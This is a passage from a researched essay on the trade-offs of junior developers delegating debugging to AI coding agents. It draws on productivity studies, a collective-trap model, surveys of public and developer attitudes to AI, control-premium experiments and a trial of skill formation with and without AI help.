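Other estimates are lower. The abstract of *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%. A trial by the research organisation METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers.

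More output doesn't always mean more value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. A defender of delegation could reply that someone who builds a small app for her own use gains something that ratings and downloads don't measure.

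The junior should count time saved on the finished job. If the agent saves her two hours on each bug but takes up one hour of a reviewer's time, the total saving falls from 200 hours to 100. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the chance that she will need to debug alone is below one in six.

### When the view holds

The second view holds only if the tool remains available. Losing one product may not matter much. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, after Claude Code had become its main tool. An outage or a price rise that affected every supplier would be more serious. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A junior developer whose next employer won't pay that much may need the skills she didn't learn.

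Somebody also has to catch the tool's mistakes. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but people only undo mistakes they notice. People disagree about whether the junior could notice them without having learned to debug.

Finally, she has to estimate what she would lose by lacking the skill, which is hard because she has never had it. A senior colleague can tell her how often he has needed it, but most of his experience comes from before agents existed. Suppose they can only narrow her chance of having to debug alone to somewhere between 10% and 60%. With the original savings, delegating is worthwhile at the low end of that range but not at the high end, so they can't use the rule to decide. They don't need an estimate for regular expressions, because delegating those is worthwhile whatever the chance is.

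## The view that people are pushed into reliance they do not want

People who hold the third view think that other people's choices often determine whether a junior developer delegates. She may want to learn to fix bugs herself but still use the agent, because those choices would leave her worse off if she refused. The rule for when to delegate compares her gains and losses as if nobody else's choices affected them.

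### A trap for two people

Suppose the online shop has hired two juniors, Ana and Ben, for a trial year and will keep whichever of them fixes more bugs. What each would learn by working unaided is worth 1 point to them. A junior who uses the agent while the other does not gains a better chance of the job, worth 2 points, and the other loses as much. If both work in the same way, their chances are even. The table gives the results, counting the year in which both work unaided as 0. (The numbers are invented.)

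| | Ben works unaided | Ben uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works unaided | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −2, Ben +1 |
| Ana uses the agent | Ana +1, Ben −2 | Ana −1, Ben −1 |

If Ben works unaided, Ana gets 1 point with the agent and 0 without it. If Ben uses the agent, she gets −1 with it and −2 without it. Each does better with the agent whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is a collective trap, in which each person gains by using something because others do, though all would prefer that fewer did. Economists call the two-person version the prisoner's dilemma.

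The result depends on two quantities. Let L be the value of the learning that a junior loses by using the agent, and R the value of getting ahead of the other. Using the agent is the better choice for each of them when R is greater than L, and leaves both worse off when L is greater than zero. The trap therefore exists when

0 < L < R.

If the agent frees Ana for work that teaches her more, L is negative and she is better off, as people who hold the second view would expect. If L is greater than R, she can reasonably refuse to use the agent.

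In Lambiotte's model, people got stuck because they copied their colleagues without looking ahead. Ana and Ben can foresee everything and still get stuck. They could promise each other to work unaided, but each would gain by quietly breaking the promise. Their team leader could prevent this by keeping the junior who best explains her fixes, instead of the one who fixes the most bugs. But their employer may have little reason to make that change, since more bugs get fixed when both juniors use the agent.

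### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

We can't detect such a trap by counting users, because people in a trap use the product too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found a way to measure it for social media in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked each student how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer drew the offer at random. Students whose price was below the offer could receive the full offer, so overstating their price could only lose them a deal they wanted. The researchers then repeated the question, asking students to assume that the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, each student chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating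 TikTok for all participating students, including themselves. They could demand a payment or give up money to make the deactivation happen.

The opening question compares using TikTok with being the only one without it, and the final one compares using it with a campus where nobody has it. Write u(1, X) for the value of using the product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for the value of not using it. The two measures are then

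u(1, X) − u(0, X) and u(1, X) − u(0, 0).

A person is in the trap when the first difference is positive and the second is negative. When Ben uses the agent, Ana's first difference is −1 − (−2) = 1 and her second is −1 − 0 = −1.

On average, the 371 TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the platform by themselves and $39 to leave if the researchers had asked the others to leave too. But they would have paid $24 to have everyone leave, including themselves. The 235 Instagram users wanted $47 to leave by themselves and would have paid $6 to have everyone leave. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if the product had not existed on their campus. When the researchers asked 272 users of navigation apps the same questions, the value of those apps stayed positive, so the method does not classify every product as a trap.

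Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok and Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. However, 33% of these TikTok users mentioned addiction or poor self-control, which would be a problem even if their friends left. This fits the view that people give up control for comfort.

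The dollar amounts are uncertain. The campus-wide deactivation never took place because the researchers could not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, and students in the Instagram and navigation experiments had estimated only about a 45% chance of reaching that number. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, so the averages may not hold for students in general. The share of people in the trap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, 33% of its users said yes, compared with 60% based on their choices about money.

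*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can profit from a trap of this kind by making life worse for people without its product, which increases demand without making the product better. An employer who ranked its developers by how much AI they used would have a similar effect, because those who used it less would be worse off.

### Parents who buy AI and support restrictions on it

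Three of the same economists have since looked for this pattern in AI use. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The parents gave a price for each of several levels of AI use among other teenagers, and offered over 60% more at 80% use than at 20%.

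According to an account from the business school Chicago Booth, some of the parents also read about an experiment in which high-school students with access to GPT did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. This changed their beliefs about the long-run effects and made them much more likely to support restrictions at school, but it hardly changed what they would pay. A parent can consistently pay for the subscription and support restrictions, since refusing the subscription would put her own child behind, while a school rule would apply to everyone.

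Social pressure is a likelier explanation for why parents pay more when others do than a belief that popular AI is better. In follow-up experiments, information about other teenagers' use did not significantly change how good parents thought the AI was. Students may also feel this pressure, like one in South Korea who used AI because classmates did.

The experiment falls short of proving a trap. The parents only said they supported a restriction, whereas the TikTok users gave up money for theirs. The parents were also choosing for someone else. And if demand rises by about 60% between the two levels of AI use, then when only one teenager in five used AI, demand was already about three-fifths of the higher figure. Many parents would evidently buy the subscription with little pressure from others.

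### What junior developers and students describe

For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed ten senior developers and ten juniors with no more than a year of full-time experience. Sixteen of the 20 said their companies actively encourage AI use, and three had to use particular tools regularly. Six described a subtle loss of control because management presented AI as a fact rather than a choice. Three seniors, however, said their employers did not allow agents.

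Feng and colleagues conclude that company policy limits developers' agency more than their own preferences do. The interviews support the claim that policy comes before preference, since developers can choose only among the tools their employers permit. But the interviews can't show which matters more, and juniors whose companies encouraged AI still used it in very different ways.

Some junior developers relied heavily on AI. One always asked AI before starting to debug, and when GitHub Copilot stopped working for a while, noticed how dependent they had become. Another compared coding with agents to "free-falling". Others avoided AI for some work because they wanted to learn. One of them expected to finish sooner with an agent but was not sure they would be any faster the next time. The same junior could switch between relying on AI and avoiding it. Juniors tended to trust themselves in code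 they knew and trusted the tool more in unfamiliar code.

The researchers also gave the juniors 30 minutes to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar web application with the coding tool Cursor. Five fixed all three. The junior who had worried about learning mostly asked about concepts, fixed none, and said afterwards that it would have been better to use the agent more. A manager who judged the juniors by the number of bugs fixed would have ranked that junior last. But relying heavily on the agent did not guarantee success, since another junior who did so fixed only one bug.

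Four of the ten participants said they would not have used AI if they had been given much more time. Two who preferred asking the tool questions switched to letting it edit the code. This suggests deadlines can change how people work, although the researchers set this deadline themselves and had no comparison group without one.

Pressure can also come from a lack of other help. One junior said senior colleagues were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. When another junior's mentoring ended, the mentor suggested taking any further questions to ChatGPT. Help from other people had become harder for both juniors to get, although no rule required them to use AI.

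Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada for a semester. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and the course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers ran three surveys and four focus groups about the experience. Students described three conditions that pushed them towards relying on AI: unfamiliar technology, deadlines they could not control, and an expectation that they would use it. The researchers note that junior developers face all three.

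Some students first let AI make design decisions, and later accepted code they could not judge. They then got stuck in programs they had made but did not understand, and needed AI even more to get out. They felt ashamed and frustrated, and lost interest in the work. Cassee and colleagues think this loss of motivation gave the students less reason to stop relying on AI. If they are right, people who start relying on AI under pressure could continue after the pressure ends, because they no longer care enough about the work to do it themselves.

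Other students on the same course kept control or regained it. Some already knew the technologies, and others learned them when they realised what they were missing. Their accounts suggest that later deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI helped them do this, but the study had no comparison group to separate the effects of the two. It also relies on the researchers' interpretation of students' own words, because the multiple-choice survey questions did not detect the problem.

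Both studies are small, and Feng and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals. Interviews and focus groups can show how pressure works, but not how common it is.

### Employers that require AI or count its use

In November 2026, Hale's *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* reported that developers are using AI to keep managers happy, citing a survey of 1,000 developers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. TechRadar's *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* reports that half of the developers said they use AI because they need to show that they can. It also reports that about 47% said their employer judges them on how much they use AI instead of on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use is becoming a measure of performance or is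 already among their formal targets.

TechRadar's article overstates some of this. Its headline says most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI, but the figure is 37%. It also says half use AI only to impress their managers, which is hard to believe. In an earlier survey of 240 British and American developers, The Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding* (2026), 87% said vibe coding saves them time and 71% said it makes them better at their job. Many developers probably find AI useful and also feel they have to be seen using it.

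A survey of 700 developers and managers for Harness, a software company, provides similar evidence. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports that 54% of the developers fear evaluations linked to their use of AI. Trevor Stuart, a senior vice president at Harness, says managers once saw only the change a developer submitted, but now "you can see every keystroke". The 54% figure does not show how many employers carry out such evaluations. Adaptavist and Harness both sell to companies with software teams, so they may benefit from publicity about badly managed AI.

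An employer can create much the same pressure without mentioning AI. The developers in the study by He and colleagues could choose how much to use AI, but few could have expected to meet the company's goal of doubled output without it.

If Ana's employer sets a target for AI use and meeting it is worth m to her, she will use the agent when R + m is greater than L. If m alone is greater than L, she will use it even if Ben leaves and she has no rival. She is then following an instruction, not caught in a collective trap. Her employer could remove this pressure by dropping the target, whereas neither Ana nor Ben could end their rivalry alone. But the employer may feel less free to drop it if it believes competing firms are getting more work out of their developers.

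Targets also make figures on AI use harder to interpret. Nis Frome of Coderbyte, a company that tests programmers, told IT Brew that a developer can use a lot of AI without being productive.

### Developers whom nobody is pushing

Pressure from employers can't explain everyone who relies on AI. Simon Willison has no manager and enjoys his work more with AI tools. METR has had trouble recruiting developers for a trial that requires doing some tasks without AI, even though they would choose their own projects.

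ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* reports that 63% of the 1,000 developers in an Adaptavist survey said they learn less through hands-on coding because of AI. Yet only 31% of early-career developers and 44% of mid-career developers would remove it from the workplace if they could. The question about removing AI is close to the final question in the TikTok experiment, because it asks about a workplace where nobody has the tool. It did not involve money, and some developers may want to keep AI for reasons unrelated to their own learning. Still, the answers suggest that a large minority of juniors could be in a trap in the strict sense, but probably not most of them.

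Some of the juniors whom Feng and colleagues interviewed described benefits. One said that finishing tasks sooner let them work on more things and so learn more. Another used the time saved to discuss design questions with coworkers. For these juniors, L may be close to zero or even negative, in which case they are not in a trap.

People who hold the third view can reply that pressure does not have to come from a manager. Open-source developers compare themselves with one another, and the students' accounts suggest that someone who learned to rely on AI at work may keep the habit at home. Both explanations are plausible, but if every use of AI counted as a result of past or present pressure, no evidence could count against the view.

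A fairer test is whether people use AI less when the pressure falls. Some evidence suggests they do. Parents would pay less for it when fewer teenagers used it, some students regained control when deadlines relaxed, and four juniors said they would have worked without AI if they had had more time. But the parents' demand fell only partly, and the juniors might not have done what they said. The developers who were reluctant to join METR's trial already faced little outside pressure.

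A software team would be a good place to run the TikTok experiment again. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that their method would be more credible if small groups gave up a product together, and a team of eight developers could actually work without agents for four weeks. Researchers could ask each member how much money she would want to give up agents by herself, and how much if the whole team gave them up. If the two amounts were about the same, her colleagues' use would not be the reason she keeps using them. If she wanted $500 to stop by herself but would pay to have everyone stop, she would be in Ana's position. The experiment would still not measure pressure from outside the team, such as the worry that other applicants for her next job will have used agents all along.

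## What the public says it wants, and what people pay to keep control

People may hand work to AI because they like the trade, or despite misgivings. In the United States, misgivings are common and have grown while more people have started using the tools. But people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up, so economists have run experiments in which people earn less if they choose to keep control of a decision. These experiments measure roughly how much people value control.

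### Worry and use have grown together

Since 2021, the polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the answers of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Opinion has shifted most among adults under 30, where the share who are more concerned rose from 31% to 55% and the share who are more excited fell from 25% to 11%.

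Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed its question in between. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, and 38% of employed adults use them for work.

The half who worry and the half who use chatbots probably overlap. Most adults under 30 use chatbots and most are more concerned than excited about AI, so at least some users in that age group must be more concerned than excited. Adults under 30 are also more likely than those aged 50 or over to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years (48% against 37%).

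People view the chatbots they use more favorably than the future of AI. Of all adults, 30% say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users report a benefit. Yet 40% of adults expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expect it to do good. They are less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% expecting a benefit.

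A junior developer can therefore honestly tell a pollster that AI worries her and then use a chatbot to fix the voucher bug. The chatbot helps her immediately, while the harm she fears is years away and would come mostly from what millions of other people do, so fixing the bug without AI would hardly reduce it. The parents who would buy their teenager an AI subscription and also support restrictions at school were in much the same position.

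Americans may be unusually worried about AI. Pew has polled 24 other countries and found less concern in many of them, according to a summary republished by NASCUS, an association of credit-union regulators (*ICYMI*, 2026).

### What people fear losing

For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how the increased use of AI would affect people's abilities. Most of the respondents not shown in the table expected no difference or were not sure.

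| Ability | AI will make people better at it | AI will make people worse at it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 29% | 38% |
| Making difficult decisions | 19% | 40% |
| Thinking creatively | 16% | 53% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 5% | 50% |

In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own because of AI. Only 21% were as concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use it. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found in a July 2025 survey that American adults expect AI to change many human capacities mostly for the worse.

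Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human skills and connections. One woman in her thirties thought that "a sizable portion of humanity is inclined to seek the path of least resistance", which is close to the first view, that people will give up control for comfort. But her remark and Pew's questions were about people in general. Someone can expect AI to make people worse at solving problems and still not notice or suspect any change in herself.

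In June 2025, 61% of Americans said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. An earlier Pew Research Center report, *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, found that experts largely want more control too. By control, people could mean deciding when to open a chatbot, or having a say when a hospital or an employer uses AI on them. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their health care, and nearly half did not know whether it was used there. That kind of control has little to do with convenience, because the patient didn't choose the tool, so the 61% figure doesn't show that most people oppose handing work to AI.

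Most Americans apparently want a small amount of help from AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% would let it assist with their day-to-day tasks, including 60% who would accept only a little help and 13% who would accept a lot.

### The people who would miss AI most

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over with the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025, and showed them a list of 20 possible harms from AI. Of those surveyed, 56% were at least somewhat worried about cognitive dependency, where AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. Only job loss worried more people, at 64%.

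Anthropic then asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. That means roughly 11% of Americans worry about dependency and expect significant disruption, while roughly 15% expect it but don't worry. Most of the people who expect significant disruption are therefore not worried about dependency. Americans who use AI at work every day are also less likely to worry about dependency than those who never use it at work (46% against 62%).

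Someone who holds the first view could take this as a sign that reliance dulls people's sense of the risk. Someone who thinks delegation is usually wise could answer that regular users know the tools and have found the fear exaggerated. A simpler explanation is that people who feared dependence avoided AI from the start, which would produce the same figures without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over several years to tell which explanation is right.

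The survey also asked about 14 kinds of work task. For most of them, a majority of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, where they thought AI was most capable. But people were more willing to accept AI on tasks they thought it did well, so some of their reluctance may come from doubts about the tools' quality and could fade as the tools improve.

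### What 81,000 users hope and fear

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers people who have already chosen to use AI. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work while AI handled the routine tasks. Another 14% wanted help managing their daily lives, and 11% wanted more free time. Many who first talked about productivity turned out to care more about what they could do with the hours they saved. A freelancer in Japan wanted to "use less brain power on client problems" and read more books. On the second view, that is a sensible trade, and the freelancer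 is entitled to make it.

When asked how AI could develop against their wishes, 27% of respondents mentioned unreliable answers, 22% jobs and the economy, 22% a loss of autonomy, and 16% cognitive atrophy, the decline of thinking skills through lack of use. Respondents could name several concerns and raised 2.3 on average. About 11% had none. The same person often had both hopes and fears. Those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. An Israeli lawyer who saves time by using AI to review contracts wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

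People were more likely to have seen the benefits they described than the harms. About a third of respondents talked about learning with AI, and 91% of them had already seen it help. About a sixth talked about cognitive atrophy, and 46% of them had seen it. Atrophy may be less common so far, but it's also harder to notice in oneself than a new skill. Educators, who can observe it in other people, were two and a half to three times as likely as the average respondent to have seen it. Tradespeople had seen a lot of learning (45%) and very little atrophy (4%). Anthropic suggests that AI helps people learn more when they have chosen to learn than when an institution sets the task and AI offers a shortcut. Junior developers are between the two, since they chose the trade but their employers set the tasks.

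Users in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more positive about AI than those in Europe and the United States. Claude classed 24% of interviews from sub-Saharan Africa as negative, compared with 36% of those from Western Europe. Cognitive atrophy came up most often in East Asia, at 18%. Anthropic points out that AI has spread less in poorer regions, so its effects on work may still seem remote there.

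The survey covered users of one product, not the public. They liked Claude enough to keep using it and to spend time talking to it about AI, and the interview began with their hopes. At least 60% of respondents in every country had a positive view of AI overall, whereas only 9% of American adults told Pew they were more excited than concerned. The questions differ, but much of that gap probably comes from who answered. Because the respondents use AI willingly, their fears are harder to dismiss. More than a fifth of them brought up a loss of autonomy, so that worry is evidently not limited to people who avoid AI.

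### Betting on oneself

Economists have measured how much people care about control by estimating a control premium, the money that people give up in an experiment to keep a decision in their own hands. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured it with a quiz, and a 2012 version of the paper describes the procedure.

Most participants were students at the University of Delaware, and each had an anonymous partner. A participant saw ten questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's for 15 seconds each, enough time to judge their difficulty but hardly enough to solve them. For each question, she estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would later answer it correctly. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner did so on a question from the partner's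 quiz. The screen showed her estimates for the two questions but not the questions themselves.

The estimates matter because a person who bets on herself may just be overconfident. But overconfidence cannot explain the bet if she put her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 55%, because by her own estimates she would be giving up an expected $1 (5% of $20).

Owens and colleagues also had to give her a reason to estimate honestly. For some participants, a computer picked one question and drew a random percentage. When her estimate was higher than the draw, she received $20 if the answer was correct. Otherwise, she got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning $20. Suppose she believed her chance was 50% but claimed 70%, and the computer drew 60%. She would then have what she believed was a 50% chance of winning, when an honest estimate would have given her 60%.

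If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates of their chances imply they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of their choices. They actually did so in 64.9%. On average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. In the 2012 version this came to $0.62 to $1.19 a bet. The average participant would therefore accept a 3 to 6 percentage point lower chance of winning if the result depended on her own answer.

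Participants varied widely around that average. In the 2012 version, the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

The premium hardly fell in sessions where the researchers told participants how their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had previously answered the question correctly. This suggests that people don't bet on themselves mainly because they dislike the uncertainty of relying on a stranger. In other sessions, participants saw the questions but gave no estimates, and they bet on themselves more often. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the two percentages side by side makes people ashamed to pick the worse bet, so the main results may understate the premium. It's also possible that participants were more overconfident when they didn't have to give estimates.

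### Running a project or handing it over

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a delegation game, which is closer to a decision at work than a bet on a quiz answer is. A 2013 working paper by Bartling and colleagues describes the game in detail. One player was a manager who could run a project herself or let an employee run it. Whoever ran it chose between two versions, one better for the manager and the other better for the employee. That player also chose a level of effort, which was just a number. A higher number cost more money and made the project more likely to succeed.

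A manager may refuse to delegate because she expects the employee to be lazy or to pick the wrong version. The researchers wanted to distinguish this from valuing the decision for its own sake, so they asked her for the least effort the employee would have to make for her to hand over the project. At that level of effort, keeping the project and delegating it must be equally attractive to her.

Each option at that point amounts to a lottery, with a certain chance of a certain payment. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers showed her the two lotteries without any mention of managers or projects and found out what sure sum of money each was worth to her. If V(keep) and V(delegate) are those sums, and c is what she will pay simply to make the decision, then

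V(keep) + c = V(delegate).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values the lottery from keeping the project at $60 and the lottery from delegating it at $70. She had treated the two as equal when keeping the project also gave her the right to decide, so that right was worth $10 to her.

On average, participants valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the lotteries in which they kept control. This premium appeared in all ten versions of the game, and most participants placed some value on deciding. The premium rose with the amount of money at stake, so it was not just a small sum people could easily ignore. It was also larger when the manager and the employee wanted similar things. If that carries over to software, making a coding agent follow instructions more faithfully would not remove developers' wish to decide for themselves.

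Both experiments used human partners, and people might mind depending on a machine less than depending on a person. Whether they do depends partly on why they value control. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: independence from other people, power and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. A person who uses an AI agent doesn't have to obey anyone, so wanting independence from others would give her little reason to avoid it, but wanting to rely on herself would give her a reason. Freundt and Herz, who used a different method with a large online sample, confirmed that some people value making their own choices for its own sake and found that they differ a good deal in how much.

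*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they were allowed to change the prediction slightly. If a small change is enough to satisfy people, a junior developer may feel in charge because she can reject the agent's repair, even if she never does. Tocqueville similarly expected citizens to put up with their guardian because they had elected it.

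### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted. She would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, but she would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life. He took this to show that we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if we do.

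A coding agent differs largely from that machine because the basket page it repairs is real. The voucher case is closer to Nozick's "result machine", which would bring about in the world whatever a person would have brought about by her own efforts. Such machines disturbed Nozick because they would live our lives for us. This objection is serious if finding faults is part of the working life the junior wants, but it has little force if debugging is a chore that keeps her from making the shop usable for blind customers.

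In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that their life had been a simulation, and to choose between staying in it and returning to reality. About half chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, and a large majority did when told that they were really prisoners. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, far more should have left. De Brigard concluded that many people who refuse Nozick's machine do so out of attachment to the life they already have. Attachment can't explain everything, since about half of those told nothing about their real life were willing to leave a familiar one for it. De Brigard's samples were also small, and people can't say with much confidence what they would do in such a situation.

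Still, the result makes opinions about AI harder to interpret. A programmer with twenty years' experience who says she prefers to debug by hand may partly be defending what she is used to. A developer who has worked with agents since her first week may refuse to give them up for the same reason, which could help explain why only 31% of early-career developers would remove AI from the workplace. It would be more informative to ask both groups whether they would switch, and see whether they favour the same way of working. If programmers who work by hand refused to switch to agents, and agent users were glad to switch to working by hand, attachment to what they are used to could not explain both answers.

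### Why people who value control may still give it up

The experiments are evidence that people value control. They also measure how much money people would give up to keep it, and a good enough tool can offer more than that. Suppose a developer would give up to 15% of what a task earns her to do it by her own judgement. She keeps the task if an agent would earn her 10% more, but hands it over if a better agent would earn her 30% more, even though she values control as much as before. A rise in delegation is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped valuing control. Higher stakes don't necessarily make her keep the task, because the extra money the agent would earn her can grow with them.

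Keeping control took almost no extra work in either experiment. The students in Delaware had to take the quiz whichever way they bet, and the managers in the delegation game paid for effort with money rather than work. A junior developer who keeps the voucher bug, however, has to spend an afternoon on it. People who would give up a dollar to stay in control may be less willing to put up with four hours of tedium, or they may enjoy the work and need no persuading, and these experiments don't show which.

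The experiments also priced decisions one at a time. A student who bet on her partner's answer was no worse at quizzes afterwards, and she could bet on herself in the next round. A junior developer loses practice with every bug she delegates to AI, so she may gradually lose a skill she would have refused to give up all at once. To show that people accept disempowerment for comfort, researchers would need to describe the whole trade to them, including the skill they would lose, and let them choose, which none of the surveys or experiments described here did.

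## What experiments show about programmers' skills

In recent experiments, programmers did a task with or without AI, and then all of them took a test without it. The gap in scores between the two groups directly measures how much less people learn when they delegate to AI. Most of these experiments cover an hour's work or less, so they are better evidence about what happens when a junior developer hands over a few bugs than about how her skills develop over several years.

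### Learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and asked them to work with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as an answer from a database. Developers often have to learn a new library on the job, much as the junior has to learn the shop's basket code.

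Participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

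The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants were not allowed to use AI. They had to find bugs in short pieces of code, work out what other pieces did, and answer questions about how Trio works. They did not have to write code, because the researchers didn't want minor syntax errors to lower scores.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without it. Cohen's d was 0.738, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. The p-value was 0.010, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big in about one experiment in a hundred. With 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

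Shen and Tamkin also give the loss as 17%, but about 15 percentage points is a safer figure, because 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise, repeats their figure as "a 17% reduction". Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% and 67%, which are 17 percentage points apart, but a chart in the same summary puts the unaided group at about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point loss. As a share of the unaided group's score, the loss is nearly a quarter (15.4 / 65.4 = 24%).

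Participants with AI gained little time in return. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot, which used up time it might have saved them. The averages may also understate the saving, because four participants without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

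How much time AI saves depends heavily on the task. In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster, and the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main trial (d = 1.7). Several unaided participants had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added hints about it for the main trial. Studies of other programming work also disagree about speed. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) compare the Copilot trials, in which output was higher with AI, with METR's trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI. They suspect that AI saves time on new code but slows work on large, mature programs.

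The Trio tasks involved new code, so that explanation would not account for the small time saving. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but hinder them from learning something new. If that is right, a junior developer would save the least time on the tasks she could learn the most from.

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the typical unaided participant ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user only one. In Trio, for example, calling certain functions does nothing until the program "awaits" them. A participant who forgot this got a warning and had to work out what it meant, and the quiz later covered the same concept. Someone who pasted in correct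 code never saw the warning. The junior who gives the voucher bug to an agent misses the same kind of experience.

### Who took part

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but the table in the paper does not support this and shows that few were beginners. Of the 52 programmers, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, 19 for four to six years, and four for one to three years. The table counts years of coding rather than years of paid work, so someone who started at school could have seven years' experience and still be in a first job.

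The unaided group had the higher average at every level of experience, but the least experienced level had only two people in each group, which is almost no evidence about juniors. The trial does show that programmers who already know their trade learn less about a new library when a chatbot is available. A junior might lose more than they did, because she would have less knowledge to draw on. Of the 52 participants, 38 had used asyncio, another Python library for the same kind of programming, and could apply what they knew to Trio. But a junior might also be more eager to learn, and the trial is not enough to determine whether she would lose more.

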